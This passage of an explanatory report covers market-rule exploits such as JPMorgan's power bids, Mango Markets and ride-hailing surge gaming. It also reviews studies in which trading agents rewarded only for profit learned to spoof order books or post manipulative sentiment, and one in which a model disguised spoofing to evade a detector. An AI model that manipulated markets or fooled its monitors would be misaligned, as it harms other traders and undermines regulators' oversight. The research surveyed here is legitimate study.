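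On 22 September 2010, one plant earned $71,962 in the market and spent $106,567 on fuel and other running costs, a loss of $34,605. The operator then paid $159,987 to make it whole, which turned the loss into a profit of $125,382. Over six months the two plants made $27 million this way, before rent. An optimistic internal projection in October 2010 was that continuing such bids would bring in profits of $1.5 billion to $2 billion through 2018.

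The human traders did this search by trial and error, as in reinforcement learning, but they also knew the rules. FERC's staff concluded that they tested their strategies, reviewed how the market software responded, and could usually predict the outcome. In February 2011, they tried alternating low and high bids in the Midwest, but the operator's system blocked the make-whole payments, and they lost $139,000 in a day.

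The grid operators changed their rules while JPMorgan kept finding new ways to bid. JPMorgan started 10 of the 12 strategies after FERC's staff had begun investigating.

| Date | JPMorgan | Grid operators and FERC |
|---|---|---|
| September 2010 | Starts pairing $90 and −$30 bids in California | |
| October–November 2010 | Raises a Michigan plant's stated minimum running time from 4 to 20 hours | A Midwest operator intervenes by hand and prevents a payment of about $2.5 million |
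| January 2011 | Accepts any price in every third hour and bids high in between | California's operator notices suspicious bids |
| March 2011 | Stops the paired bids at Huntington Beach | California asks FERC for a rule change to block them |
| April 2011 | Bids −$30 before midnight and $999 after it | FERC approves further rule changes in May, July and August |
| July 2011–February 2012 | Bids at cost while it assesses other strategies | FERC orders a formal investigation in August |
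| March–November 2012 | Uses four more strategies in California | FERC approves another rule change and orders a second investigation in October |

In response to JPMorgan's bids, FERC approved five rule changes, four in California and one in the Midwest. They took effect from the filing date or another early date, so JPMorgan could not profit while the approvals were pending.

The midnight strategy shows why the changes didn't end the problem. The software planned one day at a time. A plant running hard at the end of one day could not stop at once, so the software had to keep buying its power for the first two hours of the next day at the new bid of $999, when the market price was about $12. In 2012 JPMorgan again bid low just before midnight, this time with plants that had to run for at least 24 hours once started. The software then had to keep them on for another 21 hours, at twice their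 estimated cost. The two strategies used different physical constraints, but both relied on software that planned only as far as midnight and on a rule that paid JPMorgan its own bid. Similarly, in simulations by Liu and colleagues, later plans reused an exploit that a patch was supposed to have closed.

Another California rule dealt with the cause more directly, because it could replace a plant owner's bid with the market price when the grid needed that plant for reliability. California ISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013) puts the excess costs avoided in 2012 at $227 million, almost all of them from JPMorgan's plants. That is the grid operator's own estimate, but the reasoning is sound, since an owner gains nothing by raising a bid that doesn't affect the payment.

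JPMorgan settled in July 2013 for $410 million, paying a $285 million penalty and returning $125 million in profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violations. FERC's staff had concluded that the bids were fraudulent because they "falsely appeared economic" to the market software. Under the earlier definitions, the California strategies were exploits, since the bids stayed within the permitted range and the formula rewarded them. The Michigan case was closer to a breach or fraud because the plant's real minimum running time was four hours, and JPMorgan's own compliance staff wrote that stating 20 hours violated the rules.

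The Los Angeles Times' *JPMorgan settles energy market rigging case for $410 million* quotes a consumer advocate who called the settlement "a very small fine" and a grid official who disagreed. The settlement was about a quarter of what JPMorgan had internally projected it would make, but several times what the first strategy earned at Huntington Beach. Whether a penalty of this size deters another trader depends mostly on how likely that trader thinks they are to be caught. The law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn presented the case as a warning to energy companies about the legal risks of exploiting loopholes.

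### Bidding programs that went round in circles

In the early 2000s, Overture auctioned places beside search results. The highest bidder for a keyword got the top place, and each advertiser paid its own bid whenever someone clicked on its link. Advertisers could change their bids at any time, and Overture offered a program that did this for them. It raised a bid one cent at a time to gain a better place, up to the advertiser's limit, and lowered it when a lower bid would keep the same place.

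*Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) gives an example with two advertisers and a minimum bid of $0.05. A click is worth $0.60 to advertiser A and $0.80 to advertiser B.

| Stage | A's bid | B's bid | Top place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has reached its limit | $0.60 | $0.61 | B |
| A gives up and saves money on second place | $0.05 | $0.61 | B |
| B needs only one cent more than A | $0.05 | $0.06 | B |
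| A can afford the top place again | $0.07 | $0.06 | A |
| B responds | $0.07 | $0.08 | B |
| They outbid each other by a cent at a time | rising to about $0.60 | rising to about $0.61 | alternates |

The cycle then starts again. On a chart, the bids form a sawtooth pattern, which Edelman and Ostrovsky found for most keywords in Overture's data from June 2002 to June 2003. B values the top place more but holds it only about half the time.

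If only one ad position is for sale and the price spends equal time at each step, the average price is halfway between 5 and 60 cents, or 32.5 cents. Under a second-price rule, in which the winner pays the next-highest bid, B would win and pay 60 cents. The example makes the loss look larger than it probably was. Edelman and Ostrovsky also estimated what Overture would have earned from a more complex auction designed to reward truthful bids. Revenue would have been about 7 to 9 per cent higher for keywords with at least ten bidders on average, but about a third lower on average across all keywords. They infer what a click was worth from each advertiser's highest bid of the week, which probably understates it, so revenue under the alternative auction could be higher than they estimated. Even so, the data do not show that the cycles cost Overture money on most keywords.

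The format also rewarded speed. In *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*, Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz imagine two ad slots and three advertisers, who value a click at $10, $4 and $2. The first advertiser has a fast bidding program, while the others can change their bids only once a day. If the third bids $2.00, the second has no reason to bid more than $2.01, because the program would immediately outbid any higher offer. The first advertiser then gets the top slot for $2.02 per click, and would do so even if the first two advertisers valued a click far more.

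Google had introduced a different format in February 2002, and Overture later switched to it. Advertisers now paid one cent more than the next bid down. This removed the cause of the original sawtooth, because a winner's own bid no longer set its price and there was no reason to keep lowering it. Advertisers could still sometimes gain by bidding something other than their true value, and rankings did not settle down everywhere. Edelman and Ostrovsky checked ten keywords about every seven minutes in spring 2005. On both Google and Yahoo, which by then owned Overture, the median stay at the top was 14 minutes. For "mesothelioma", a cancer that gives rise to many lawsuits, two websites kept replacing each other on Yahoo for three hours. Edelman and Ostrovsky could not see the bids, so they could not be sure that this was the old cycle. Edelman and colleagues cite an analysis by Hal Varian which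 found that prices in Google's auctions were reasonably close to a stable equilibrium. The evidence doesn't establish how much strategic bidding remained after the change of format.

Nobody seems to have searched for the sawtooth bidding pattern. The programs followed fixed rules for responding to rivals' bids, and those rules and the auction format together produced the cycle. Of the cases here, this one comes closest to programs gaming a market by themselves, although the programs did not learn and Overture had supplied some of them.

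### When code pays out automatically

Mango Markets was a cryptocurrency exchange that ran on smart contracts. Customers could borrow against the value of their accounts, which the software calculated from current market prices. In October 2022 a trader named Avraham Eisenberg used two accounts to sell himself futures on more than 400 million of the exchange's own tokens, MNGO. He then bought MNGO on several other exchanges, where few people traded it, and its price rose about thirteenfold within half an hour. At a starting price of about four cents, the value of 400 million tokens went from $16 million to $208 million after the rise, so the account that had bought the futures showed a paper profit of about $192 million. Eisenberg used this profit as security to borrow about $110 million in other cryptocurrencies. The price of MNGO then collapsed, leaving the loans worth far more than the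 security behind them.

The software worked as written, so this was an exploit rather than a break-in like those in Xiao and colleagues' simulations. Eisenberg publicly described the trades as "legal open market actions, using the protocol as designed", even if the developers had not anticipated all the consequences. Apart from the claim of legality, his description closely matches the definition of an exploit. He returned about $67 million after negotiations with the exchange's token holders. A New York jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in 2024. In May 2025 the judge acquitted him of wire fraud for lack of evidence that he had made a false statement to Mango Markets, and threw out the other two convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district.

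Eisenberg found this opportunity himself, but no one at the exchange could stop the payout. A grid operator in the Midwest had blocked JPMorgan's $2.5 million, and UBS had at least been able to phone Larsen. Automatic payment is convenient for honest customers, but it also means that an exploit only has to work once.

The trade was profitable because a small market set the value of a large position. If a position gains N dollars for each one-dollar rise in the price, and pushing the price up by d dollars costs C dollars, the push is profitable when N × d is greater than C. C is low when the token is thinly traded. The exchange could have limited N by capping how many futures one person could hold, but, as with the welcome discounts, a per-account cap would fail against someone who opens many accounts.

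### India's case against Jane Street

The same arithmetic is behind a still unresolved dispute in India. Jane Street, a US trading firm, dealt heavily in options on Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares. The options pay out according to the level of the index, which depends on the share prices. In July 2025 India's market regulator, SEBI, accused the firm of moving the shares to profit from the options. According to Kansal (2025), in *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap*, the accusation covers 18 option expiry days between January 2023 and March 2025.

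In the main strategy that SEBI alleges, Jane Street bought the bank shares and their futures in the morning, which lifted the index, and took option positions that would gain if the index fell. It sold the shares and futures later in the day. In a second alleged strategy, it used large trades near the end of the day to influence the index's closing level. According to SEBI's order, circulated as the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), a firm could lose money on the shares and make much more from the options because the options market was far larger. On 17 January 2024, turnover in Bank Nifty options was 353 times turnover in the 12 shares, after adjusting for how strongly the options respond to the index. About 1.6 million participants traded the options, while only 4,675 traded all three of the largest bank shares.

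Between January 2023 and March 2025, Jane Street gained 433 billion rupees on index options and lost 77 billion on shares and futures. Its overall profit was about $4.3 billion, according to Fortune (2025). These totals do not prove manipulation, and SEBI itself cautions that profits do not indicate illegality. A firm that buys something where it is cheap and sells an equivalent where it is expensive will often lose on one side and gain more on the other. Jane Street told its staff in July 2025 that it had been doing ordinary trading of this kind. Distinguishing such trading from manipulation requires knowing whether the firm's purchases moved the index and whether they would have made sense without its options positions.

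Jane Street rejected SEBI's findings from the start (FOW, 2025). It has since told the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI, that earlier reviews by the stock exchange and SEBI found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026). The firm also argues that the shares moved regardless of its trading, and even rose when it sold (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Price rises during its sales would count against SEBI's account if they happened regularly, but a few would prove little, because a large sale can slow a rise without reversing it. SEBI also says that the firm was still running very large option positions in May 2025, after the exchange had cautioned it in February against large positions and certain trading patterns.

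SEBI barred Jane Street from the Indian market and ordered it to hand over 48.4 billion rupees, about $570 million at the time, in alleged unlawful gains. The firm deposited the money in an escrow account and SEBI lifted the ban, but as of October 2026 Jane Street had not resumed trading in India. Its current appeal is about access to documents, not the order itself. SEBI complains that the firm is using its document requests to delay the case and has never replied to the order, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026). Jane Street says it needs the order logs, including details of its counterparties, for its defence. SEBI considers the counterparties irrelevant because it does not allege collusion, as Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) explains. On 21 October 2026 the tribunal reserved its decision on the documents,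 with SEBI's investigation still open.

### The flash crash and Knight Capital

Two of the best-known disasters in automated trading involved little or no exploitation. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. In September, US regulators reported that a fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast-trading firms bought the contracts and traded them back and forth among themselves, which increased the volume and made the program sell faster. In one 14-second period these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

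The program treated high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. Deliberately inflating the volume to make the program sell at low prices would have been an exploit much like the one at Timber Hill, but regulators described an unplanned interaction. Manipulation may still have contributed. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, later pleaded guilty in the US to placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and the authorities said his orders had added to the imbalance that day.

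Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in August 2012 because of a software failure. In late July, the firm had installed new trading code on only seven of its eight servers. When it began using the code on 1 August, an instruction meant for the new code activated an old function still on the eighth server. While processing 212 customer orders, the system made more than four million trades in 45 minutes. The traders on the other side gained without needing to find a loophole, because the system was trading at a loss with anyone who dealt with it.

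Both events show that programs can do great damage in minutes, which is a reason to install limits and emergency stops. They are poor evidence about exploitation, because neither the fund company's program nor Knight's system was collecting an unintended reward from a rule. A safeguard against runaway orders would have done little to stop JPMorgan's bids, which arrived once a day and which the software processed as normal.

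### What carries over to learning agents

None of these incidents shows a learning agent finding an exploit by itself in a live market. People found the flaws at Timber Hill, in California and at Mango Markets, and Overture's bidding programs followed fixed rules. SEBI's allegation against Jane Street concerns the trades' effect on prices, so it would be much the same if a program had devised them.

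These incidents are weak evidence that adaptive agents don't search for exploits. Most of them date from before 2013, when the available software was far less capable. They also all involve someone who attracted attention, so they would not include a program that had found a profitable flaw without being noticed.

The incidents show that valuable exploits can consist entirely of ordinary bids and trades. Except for the false running time in Michigan, nobody had to forge anything or break into a computer, so any agent with permission to trade could take the same steps. Such exploits can also last for months. California's operator noticed JPMorgan's bids about four months after they began, and the last of the new strategies ended in November 2012, almost two years later.

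An agent could repeat these searches more easily in a market that responds quickly. An advertiser in Overture's auctions could try a new bid and see the resulting rank within minutes, for a few cents. JPMorgan's traders received their results once a day. At that rate, an agent would need 27 years to make 10,000 attempts on one plant, and a single bad day could cost it $139,000. Blind trial and error is therefore practical in the advertising auction but not in the live power market. There, an agent would need a simulator that reproduced the operator's software, or it would have to work out promising bids from the published rules before risking money.

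## Can a trading agent learn to manipulate prices from profit alone?

Researchers have used simulated markets to test whether an agent rewarded only for profit will start to manipulate prices. In a simulation, unlike in California's power market, a learning agent can fail thousands of times without losing real money. Most of these studies concern spoofing, a way of misleading other traders through the order book.

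The order book is an exchange's list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. Each offer names a price and a quantity, and the trader who placed it can cancel it until someone accepts. Other traders compare the offers to buy, called bids, with the offers to sell, because a large number of waiting buyers suggests that the price will rise. Suppose a trader owns 1,000 shares and the highest bid is $10.00. She places bids for 20,000 shares at $9.99. Other traders take this for strong demand and raise their own bids to $10.05. She sells them her 1,000 shares, for $50 more than she would have received at $10.00, and cancels her bids. If someone accepts her bids before she cancels them, she is left with 20,000 shares she didn't want.

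### An agent that spoofed without instructions

An early study, *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), gave a simulated trader ready-made actions such as "manipulative buy" and examined when these paid better than honest trading. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) gave its agent only ordinary actions. The agent could buy at the market price, place a bid slightly below the best one, refresh or cancel its open bids, sell everything, or do nothing. Its reward was the profit or loss on each completed trade, minus a small fee for every request it sent to the exchange.

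The agent used Q-learning, a form of RL that keeps a running estimate of what each action will eventually earn in each situation. It was tiny by current standards. Its input consisted of at most seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares or had open orders, so it could distinguish at most 128 situations.

The simulation had 1,010 other traders. A thousand of them traded on private estimates of the share's value and ignored the order book. The other ten were fast traders that predicted the next price movement from the balance of bids and offers, so a spoof could mislead only them.

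To measure spoofing, Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand and ran it in this market. A neural network then learned to distinguish that program's sequences of 20 order messages from other traders' sequences, and scored each sequence from 0 to 1. The learning agents trained for ten simulated days and then traded for another ten.

| Agent | Mean detector score | Mean daily profit | Mean daily result of a fast trader |
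|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten honest strategy | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Handwritten spoofing strategy | 0.842 | $48,627 | −$158,853 |
| Learning agent that could only buy at once, sell or wait | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Learning agent with all actions, rewarded for profit only | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| The same, with its reward reduced by the detector | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
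| The same, with its choices steered by the detector | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

The profit-only agent had learned to spoof, and its spoofing was about as recognisable as that of the program written to spoof. The agent's score is an average over six order sizes, while the profit in the table is for the largest size. It made almost twice as much with orders of 1,500 shares. With the largest orders, the ten fast traders together lost about $7 million a day. The agent collected less than 1 per cent of that, and the rest went to the thousand traders who ignored the order book.

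Byrd chose the agent's actions so that spoofing was possible, and checked beforehand that both honest trading and spoofing could make money with them. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), which reviews this research, points out that the agent spoofed only if it could place and cancel orders. Any trader on a real exchange can do both. The behaviour of the ten fast traders is much less realistic, because they kept trusting the order book while losing hundreds of thousands of dollars a day.

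The last two rows of the table show Byrd's attempts to prevent spoofing. One method multiplied each trade's profit by one minus the detector score, so a $1,000 profit with a score of 0.9 counted as $100. The other made the agent less likely to choose an action that would raise the score. Byrd concluded that the agents trained with these methods stayed profitable without learning to spoof.

The low scores support that conclusion only if the detector recognises every way of misleading the fast traders. The guided agents earned about 50 times as much as the agent that could not spoof, and each fast trader lost almost 50 times as much to them. Some of the extra profit may have come from skilful but honest use of a wider choice of actions. But the detector was part of the reward, so training could also favour manipulative sequences that it didn't flag. Byrd acknowledges that the method can only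 inhibit behaviour the detector recognises.

### Would the same thing pay on Nasdaq?

Byrd's result might depend on ten traders who were unusually easy to fool. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas used a model of a market maker to work out when its most profitable strategy would include spoofing, without training a particular agent. A market maker is a firm that offers both to buy and to sell and earns the spread, the difference between its two prices. When the most profitable strategy includes spoofing, any algorithm that finds that strategy will spoof, even though nobody has given it an action for that purpose.

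The answer depends on how other traders respond to the order book. In Nasdaq data from April 2023, immediate sell orders for Apple shares arrived about ten times as often when waiting sellers clearly outnumbered waiting buyers as when buyers clearly outnumbered sellers. For every stock studied, the best strategy included spoofing if the firm's attitude to risk fell within a certain range. A firm that strongly dislikes holding unwanted shares falls outside this range because someone may accept its misleading order. A narrow spread also discourages spoofing because there is less to gain from each trade.

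In the basic model, one large order always shifts the balance of the order book. Cartea and colleagues relaxed this assumption and found that spoofing could still be profitable for most of the stocks if the order worked between 50 and 80 per cent of the time. For Cisco and Intel, it had to work at least 80 per cent of the time, and in some cases 96 per cent. In some situations, the market maker was willing to have the misleading order accepted because it could quickly resell at a profit. This fits poorly with the US definition of spoofing as bidding with the intent to cancel.

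This is better evidence than Byrd's that the opportunity exists outside a simulator. However, the data cover traders' responses to imbalances that presumably come mostly from genuine orders. If spoofing became common, traders would have reason to pay less attention to the order book, and the measured responses would no longer apply.

### Buying and selling back at a profit

Traders can manipulate prices using only completed trades, without placing false orders. Huberman and Stanzl formalised one form of this in 2004. The trader makes a round trip, starting and ending with no holdings, yet expects a profit because of how the trades themselves move the price.

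Suppose a share's price starts at 100. A purchase executes at the current price plus the order's size, and a sale executes at the current price minus the order's size. A trader buys one unit in each of 16 steps, then sells four units in each of four steps. Whether the trader profits depends on how far each order moves the lasting price, which is the price the next order starts from.

| | Lasting price moves by the square root of order size | Lasting price moves by the order size |
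|---|---|---|
| Total paid for 16 units | 1,736 | 1,736 |
| Lasting price after the purchases | 116 | 116 |
| Prices of the four sales | 112, 110, 108, 106 | 112, 108, 104, 100 |
| Total received | 1,744 | 1,696 |
| Result | +8 | −40 |

Under the square-root rule, 16 purchases of one unit each raise the price by 16, but four sales of four units each lower it by only 8. The trader gains an advantage because small orders move the price more per unit than large ones. Under the proportional rule, this advantage disappears, and every round trip loses half the sum of the squared order sizes. In this example the squares add up to 80, so the trader loses 40.

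Without the extra cost of immediate execution, the trader would make 88, but that cost is 80, which leaves the gain of 8. If that cost were 10 per cent higher, the profit would be zero. Trading about two-thirds as much at each step would raise the profit to about 12, because the cost falls faster than the effect on the price. To profit from such a market, an agent therefore has to learn how much to trade as well as when to buy and sell.

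The simplified version of Timber Hill's pricing program described earlier had an extreme form of the same flaw, because its quote did not depend on order size at all.

### Learning the trades or estimating the formula

In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) tested whether an RL agent could find profitable round trips of this kind. They also tested whether it would do better than a trader who knew the correct formula for price movements but had to estimate its parameters from data.

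Each round had 21 steps, and a trader could buy or sell up to 15 units at each step. An order of size v permanently moved the price by 0.0001 × v^0.1. Immediate execution also raised the price of each unit bought, or lowered the price of each unit sold, by 0.0003 × v. The square-root rule above has an exponent of 0.5, and the proportional rule has an exponent of 1. With an exponent of 0.1, an order ten times as large moves the price only 26 per cent further, so the model is much easier to manipulate than the worked example. Prices also moved at random, by an amount called the volatility.

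The model-based method began with 500 or 5,000 simulated purchases, each spread evenly over 21 steps. It used these to estimate the exponent and the two price coefficients, and an optimiser then calculated the best round trip for the estimated market. The RL agent observed only the step, its holdings and the current price. One neural network chose how much to trade, and another estimated the future reward from that choice. The agent trained for 500 rounds.

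Tsaknaki and colleagues tested each strategy on 1,000 new rounds. They repeated the whole model-based procedure 100 times because its results depended heavily on the sample. The table gives the average profit per round, in units of 0.0001. For comparison, it includes two strategies calculated from the true formula, one of which could use only one purchase size and one sale size.

| Method | Low volatility (0.002) | Middle volatility (0.003) | High volatility (0.0168) |
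|---|---|---|---|
| RL, 500 rounds | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Model-based, 500 purchases | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Model-based, 5,000 purchases | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| True formula, two order sizes | 13 | 14 | 32 |
| True formula, any order sizes | 23 | 25 | 48 |

When the model-based method had ten times as much data as the RL agent, the agent earned more only at middle volatility. At low volatility, 5,000 purchases were enough to estimate the price formula well, and the model-based method earned more than twice as much as the agent. At high volatility, the agent's average of 11 was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so no method found a reliable profit. When both had the same amount of data, the agent also earned more at low volatility, where the model-based method lost money.

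The model-based losses are probably so large because some samples made trading look much cheaper than it was. The optimiser then traded far too much. Trading 15 units at each of 20 steps costs about 13,500 in the table's units for immediate execution alone, all while trying to make a profit of around 25. RL avoided this problem because it never estimated the formula, and its trades became smaller as it trained.

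The model-based method's profit of 1 at middle volatility may not be real. Tsaknaki and colleagues count it as statistically significant, but only 5 of the 100 repetitions gave an average clearly different from zero, which is about what chance would produce.

The high-volatility figures also need care. Random price movements do not change the expected profit of a fixed round trip, so the strategies based on the true formula were just as good there as elsewhere, but luck obscured their profit. If the better of these strategies really earns about 23 per round, a trader would need roughly 60,000 rounds at high volatility, winning and losing large sums along the way, to show that the profit was more than luck.

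The researchers derived the high-volatility setting from Microsoft's share price movements in April 2018. That figure covers an entire order lasting about 0.39 days, but the simulation applies it at each of the 21 steps. Spread over the steps, it would be about 0.0037, close to the middle setting. If their price coefficients are realistic, RL's best range may therefore be nearer to real conditions than the label suggests, and noise may be less likely to hide such opportunities in practice than the high-volatility results imply.

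It is less clear that the agent learned to manipulate prices from profit alone. The paper's reward formula adds the value of a purchase to the agent's score, although a purchase costs money. The agent learned to buy for 20 steps, and the simulation then made it sell everything at the last step. When the researchers reversed the sign, it sold first. Either order can be profitable because purchases and sales have equal and opposite effects on the price. The sign of the reward therefore determined whether the agent bought or sold first, and the simulation forced the final trade, so the agent mainly had to learn how much to trade. Its profits show that it learned this well, but not that an agent would discover the whole round trip by itself.

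Mizuta's 2020 study, which Tsaknaki and colleagues describe briefly, ran a genetic algorithm in an artificial market. The algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies its best candidates, arrived at a pump-and-dump pattern of driving the price up and then selling. The profit came from simulated traders who bought because the price was rising, which pushed the price up further.

### Moving the price with words

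An agent that can write has another way to influence other traders. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave an RL trader two outputs. One set how many shares to buy or sell, and the other set a sentiment score for the share, from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). A small language model turned the score into a social media post. Another program read a feed containing these posts and bought or sold according to their tone. The RL trader's reward was the change in its portfolio's value, and it had no information about what its outputs meant.

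Across nine securities, the trader's average daily profit was about $533 when it could not post and $803 when it could, an increase of 50 per cent. Its profit rose on seven of the nine. The program reading the posts lost 14 per cent more than before.

This evidence is suggestive but weak. Daily results varied by thousands of dollars, and Byrd reports no test of whether chance could explain the difference. Byrd also tested the trader on the same hour of market data it had trained on. In an earlier test without the other program, the trader's average profit was $533 on its training data but only $20 on a later period of the same day. The program that read the posts also could not learn to rely on them less, however much money it lost.

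### What changes in a real market

The victims in these experiments follow fixed rules, except in the round-trip model, where a price formula takes their place. Real traders can stop responding to a trick that costs them money, but apparently they don't always do so in time, since the US futures regulator resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, by Byrd's count. Some traders will probably remain vulnerable, because ignoring the order book altogether would also mean losing the genuine information in it.

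Costs are a more serious obstacle for round trips. In the worked example, a 10 per cent rise in one cost removed the entire profit, and real traders also pay fees. Part of an order's effect on the price may also fade before the trader can sell, and the model of Tsaknaki and colleagues leaves this out. Cartea and colleagues expect firms to do most or all of the training offline, because experiments in a live market are costly. An agent trained that way learns whatever manipulation works in the simulator, and that manipulation may not work on real traders.

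Exchanges and regulators also watch for manipulation. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) addresses detecting spoofing in real time on cryptocurrency exchanges, using the size of new orders and their distance from the best price. But detection has limits. *The Agentic Regulator* describes an experiment in which a generative model learned to spoof a simulated market and disguise it as legitimate market making. A trader can also place the misleading orders on one exchange and the real ones on another, so that neither order book shows the full sequence.

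*Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets* (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020) models an investor who takes fines into account and spoofs less as they increase. But an agent can respond to fines only if they affect its reward or if it knows about them in some other way. Byrd's profit-only agent faced no penalty for spoofing.

### The regulators' warnings

The OECD in 2021 and the Dutch markets regulator in 2023 expressed concern that trading algorithms might learn to manipulate markets. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warned that advanced trading models might learn that market stress gives them more opportunities to profit, and then act to make stress more likely. It added that manipulation or collusion could emerge without the human manager intending it or knowing about it.

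The Bank presented this as a future possibility. In April 2025 it saw no sign that autonomous AI trading models were widely used, and it noted that existing rules prohibited market manipulation and made senior managers accountable. None of the experiments above tested whether an agent would provoke a crisis to profit from it. Provoking a crisis would be harder to learn than spoofing, because crises are rare and an agent would get little practice unless its simulator produced them. A language model might not need the practice, since it could pick up the idea from text about past crises.

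The Bank's more recent statements put less emphasis on manipulation. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told a parliamentary committee that it was not taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. The letter describes an analysis of scenarios in which AI affects the economy and core financial markets, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*. The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) reports that she later told a central bankers' forum in Sintra, Portugal, that autonomous agents could cause a "market meltdown" by all reacting to the same signal in the same way.

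Agents could cause that kind of meltdown without manipulating anything. Making them more varied would reduce that danger, but it would not stop a single agent from learning to spoof. Another remark Breeden made at Sintra applies to both problems: "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (Banking Exchange, *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*).

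## What happens to ride-hailing pay rules when drivers' agents can read them?

The trading agents in the previous section had to infer from prices and profits what a market would reward. Ride-hailing drivers have mostly had to do the same, because Uber, Lyft and similar platforms set fares and assign trips with software that drivers cannot inspect. An EU law now requires platforms to explain this software in plain language, and a language model can read those explanations for a driver. But drivers learned to exploit one of the rules, surge pricing, long before platforms had to explain it.

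Surge pricing raises fares when too few drivers are available for the riders in an area. The higher fare leads some riders to wait and attracts more drivers. Since the platform counts only drivers whose apps are on, drivers can create a shortage by switching their apps off.

### Logging off to raise the fare

*Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022) quotes a 2019 ABC News report about drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. Several times a night, they switched off their apps together for a minute or two, waited for the fare to rise, and switched them on again to collect it. Drivers in London and Los Angeles recommended the same trick in online forums. The trick fits the earlier definition of an exploit because the app lets drivers go offline whenever they like, and they earn more by doing so, but riders face a shortage that surge pricing was supposed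 to relieve.

Whether drivers earn more by logging off depends partly on how many riders there are. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) describes a game between two drivers. The table applies the paper's formula to a normal fare of $20 and a maximum surge fee of $15 to show each driver's average earnings, assuming that riders accept any fare.

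| Average number of riders | Both stay online | One logs off: online driver | One logs off: offline driver | Both log off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $12.00 | $22.50 | $4.50 | $21.00 |
| 1.5 | $15.00 | $25.00 | $12.50 | $26.25 |
| 1.8 | $18.00 | $26.67 | $21.33 | $31.50 |

With 1.2 riders, the drivers would earn more if both logged off, but each can earn even more by staying online and taking the first rider, so both stay online. With 1.5 riders, a driver earns more by logging off only if the other does too, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. With 1.8 riders, a driver earns more by logging off no matter what the other does. In that case the drivers don't need an agreement, so a ban on collusion would not apply to them.

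To find out how common the practice was, Schröder and colleagues recorded about 28 million Uber price estimates in June 2019, covering 137 routes in 59 urban areas. At Reagan airport, fares surged repeatedly in the late evening, although traffic was light and the surges did not follow the number of seats on arriving planes. Six other locations showed a similar pattern, two in New York and one each in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago and Chennai. Some places, such as Brussels, had no significant surges.

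The data contain prices but not the number of drivers online, and Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that they do not directly prove that drivers caused the surges elsewhere. Some cycles could also occur without manipulation. Yu and colleagues cite work by Freund and van Ryzin in which a platform that switches between a high and a low price produces swings in supply even when no drivers act strategically. The case for manipulation is strong at Reagan airport, where reporters had described it, and weaker in the other places.

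Uber responded to the reports from Reagan airport by capping the surge fee. In the table, with a cap of $5, neither driver would gain by logging off alone, even with 1.8 riders. But the surges at the airport continued, each now stopping at the cap. A cap can backfire if riders are sensitive to price. A large surge drives riders away, which hurts the drivers who caused it, while a smaller, capped surge leaves enough riders to make logging off worthwhile.

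Yu and colleagues propose a minimum price instead. In their model, drivers go offline when the price falls below one level and return when it rises above another. Their return pushes the price down, and the cycle starts again. This can be an equilibrium, meaning that no single driver would gain by acting differently. But in markets with many drivers and riders, drivers as a group earn less than they would at a steady price. Some collect the high price, but many accept trips while it is falling, and drivers' total waiting cost is higher. The two-driver game leaves out the period of falling prices, so logging off looks better there.

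A price floor keeps the fare from dropping so low that drivers would rather wait offline. As a rule of thumb, the floor should be the price at which twice as many riders would request a trip as at the efficient steady price. If 100 people an hour would request a trip at the efficient price, the floor is the price at which 200 would. The proof assumes that riders and drivers arrive at steady rates and that the platform knows the demand curve, so a real platform would have to estimate the floor and could set it too low.

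### Why drivers refuse short trips

A driver acting alone can exploit some surge rules. In *Driver Surge Pricing*, Garg and Nazerzadeh (2019) studied the traditional method, which multiplies each fare during a surge. Suppose a driver normally earns $1 a minute, and a brief surge doubles the pay for any trip that starts during it. The table compares two ways of spending the next hour.

| | Doubled fares | Flat $20 bonus |
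|---|---|---|
| 10-minute trip, then 50 minutes of normal work | $20 + $50 = $70 | $30 + $50 = $80 |
| 60-minute trip | $120 | $80 |

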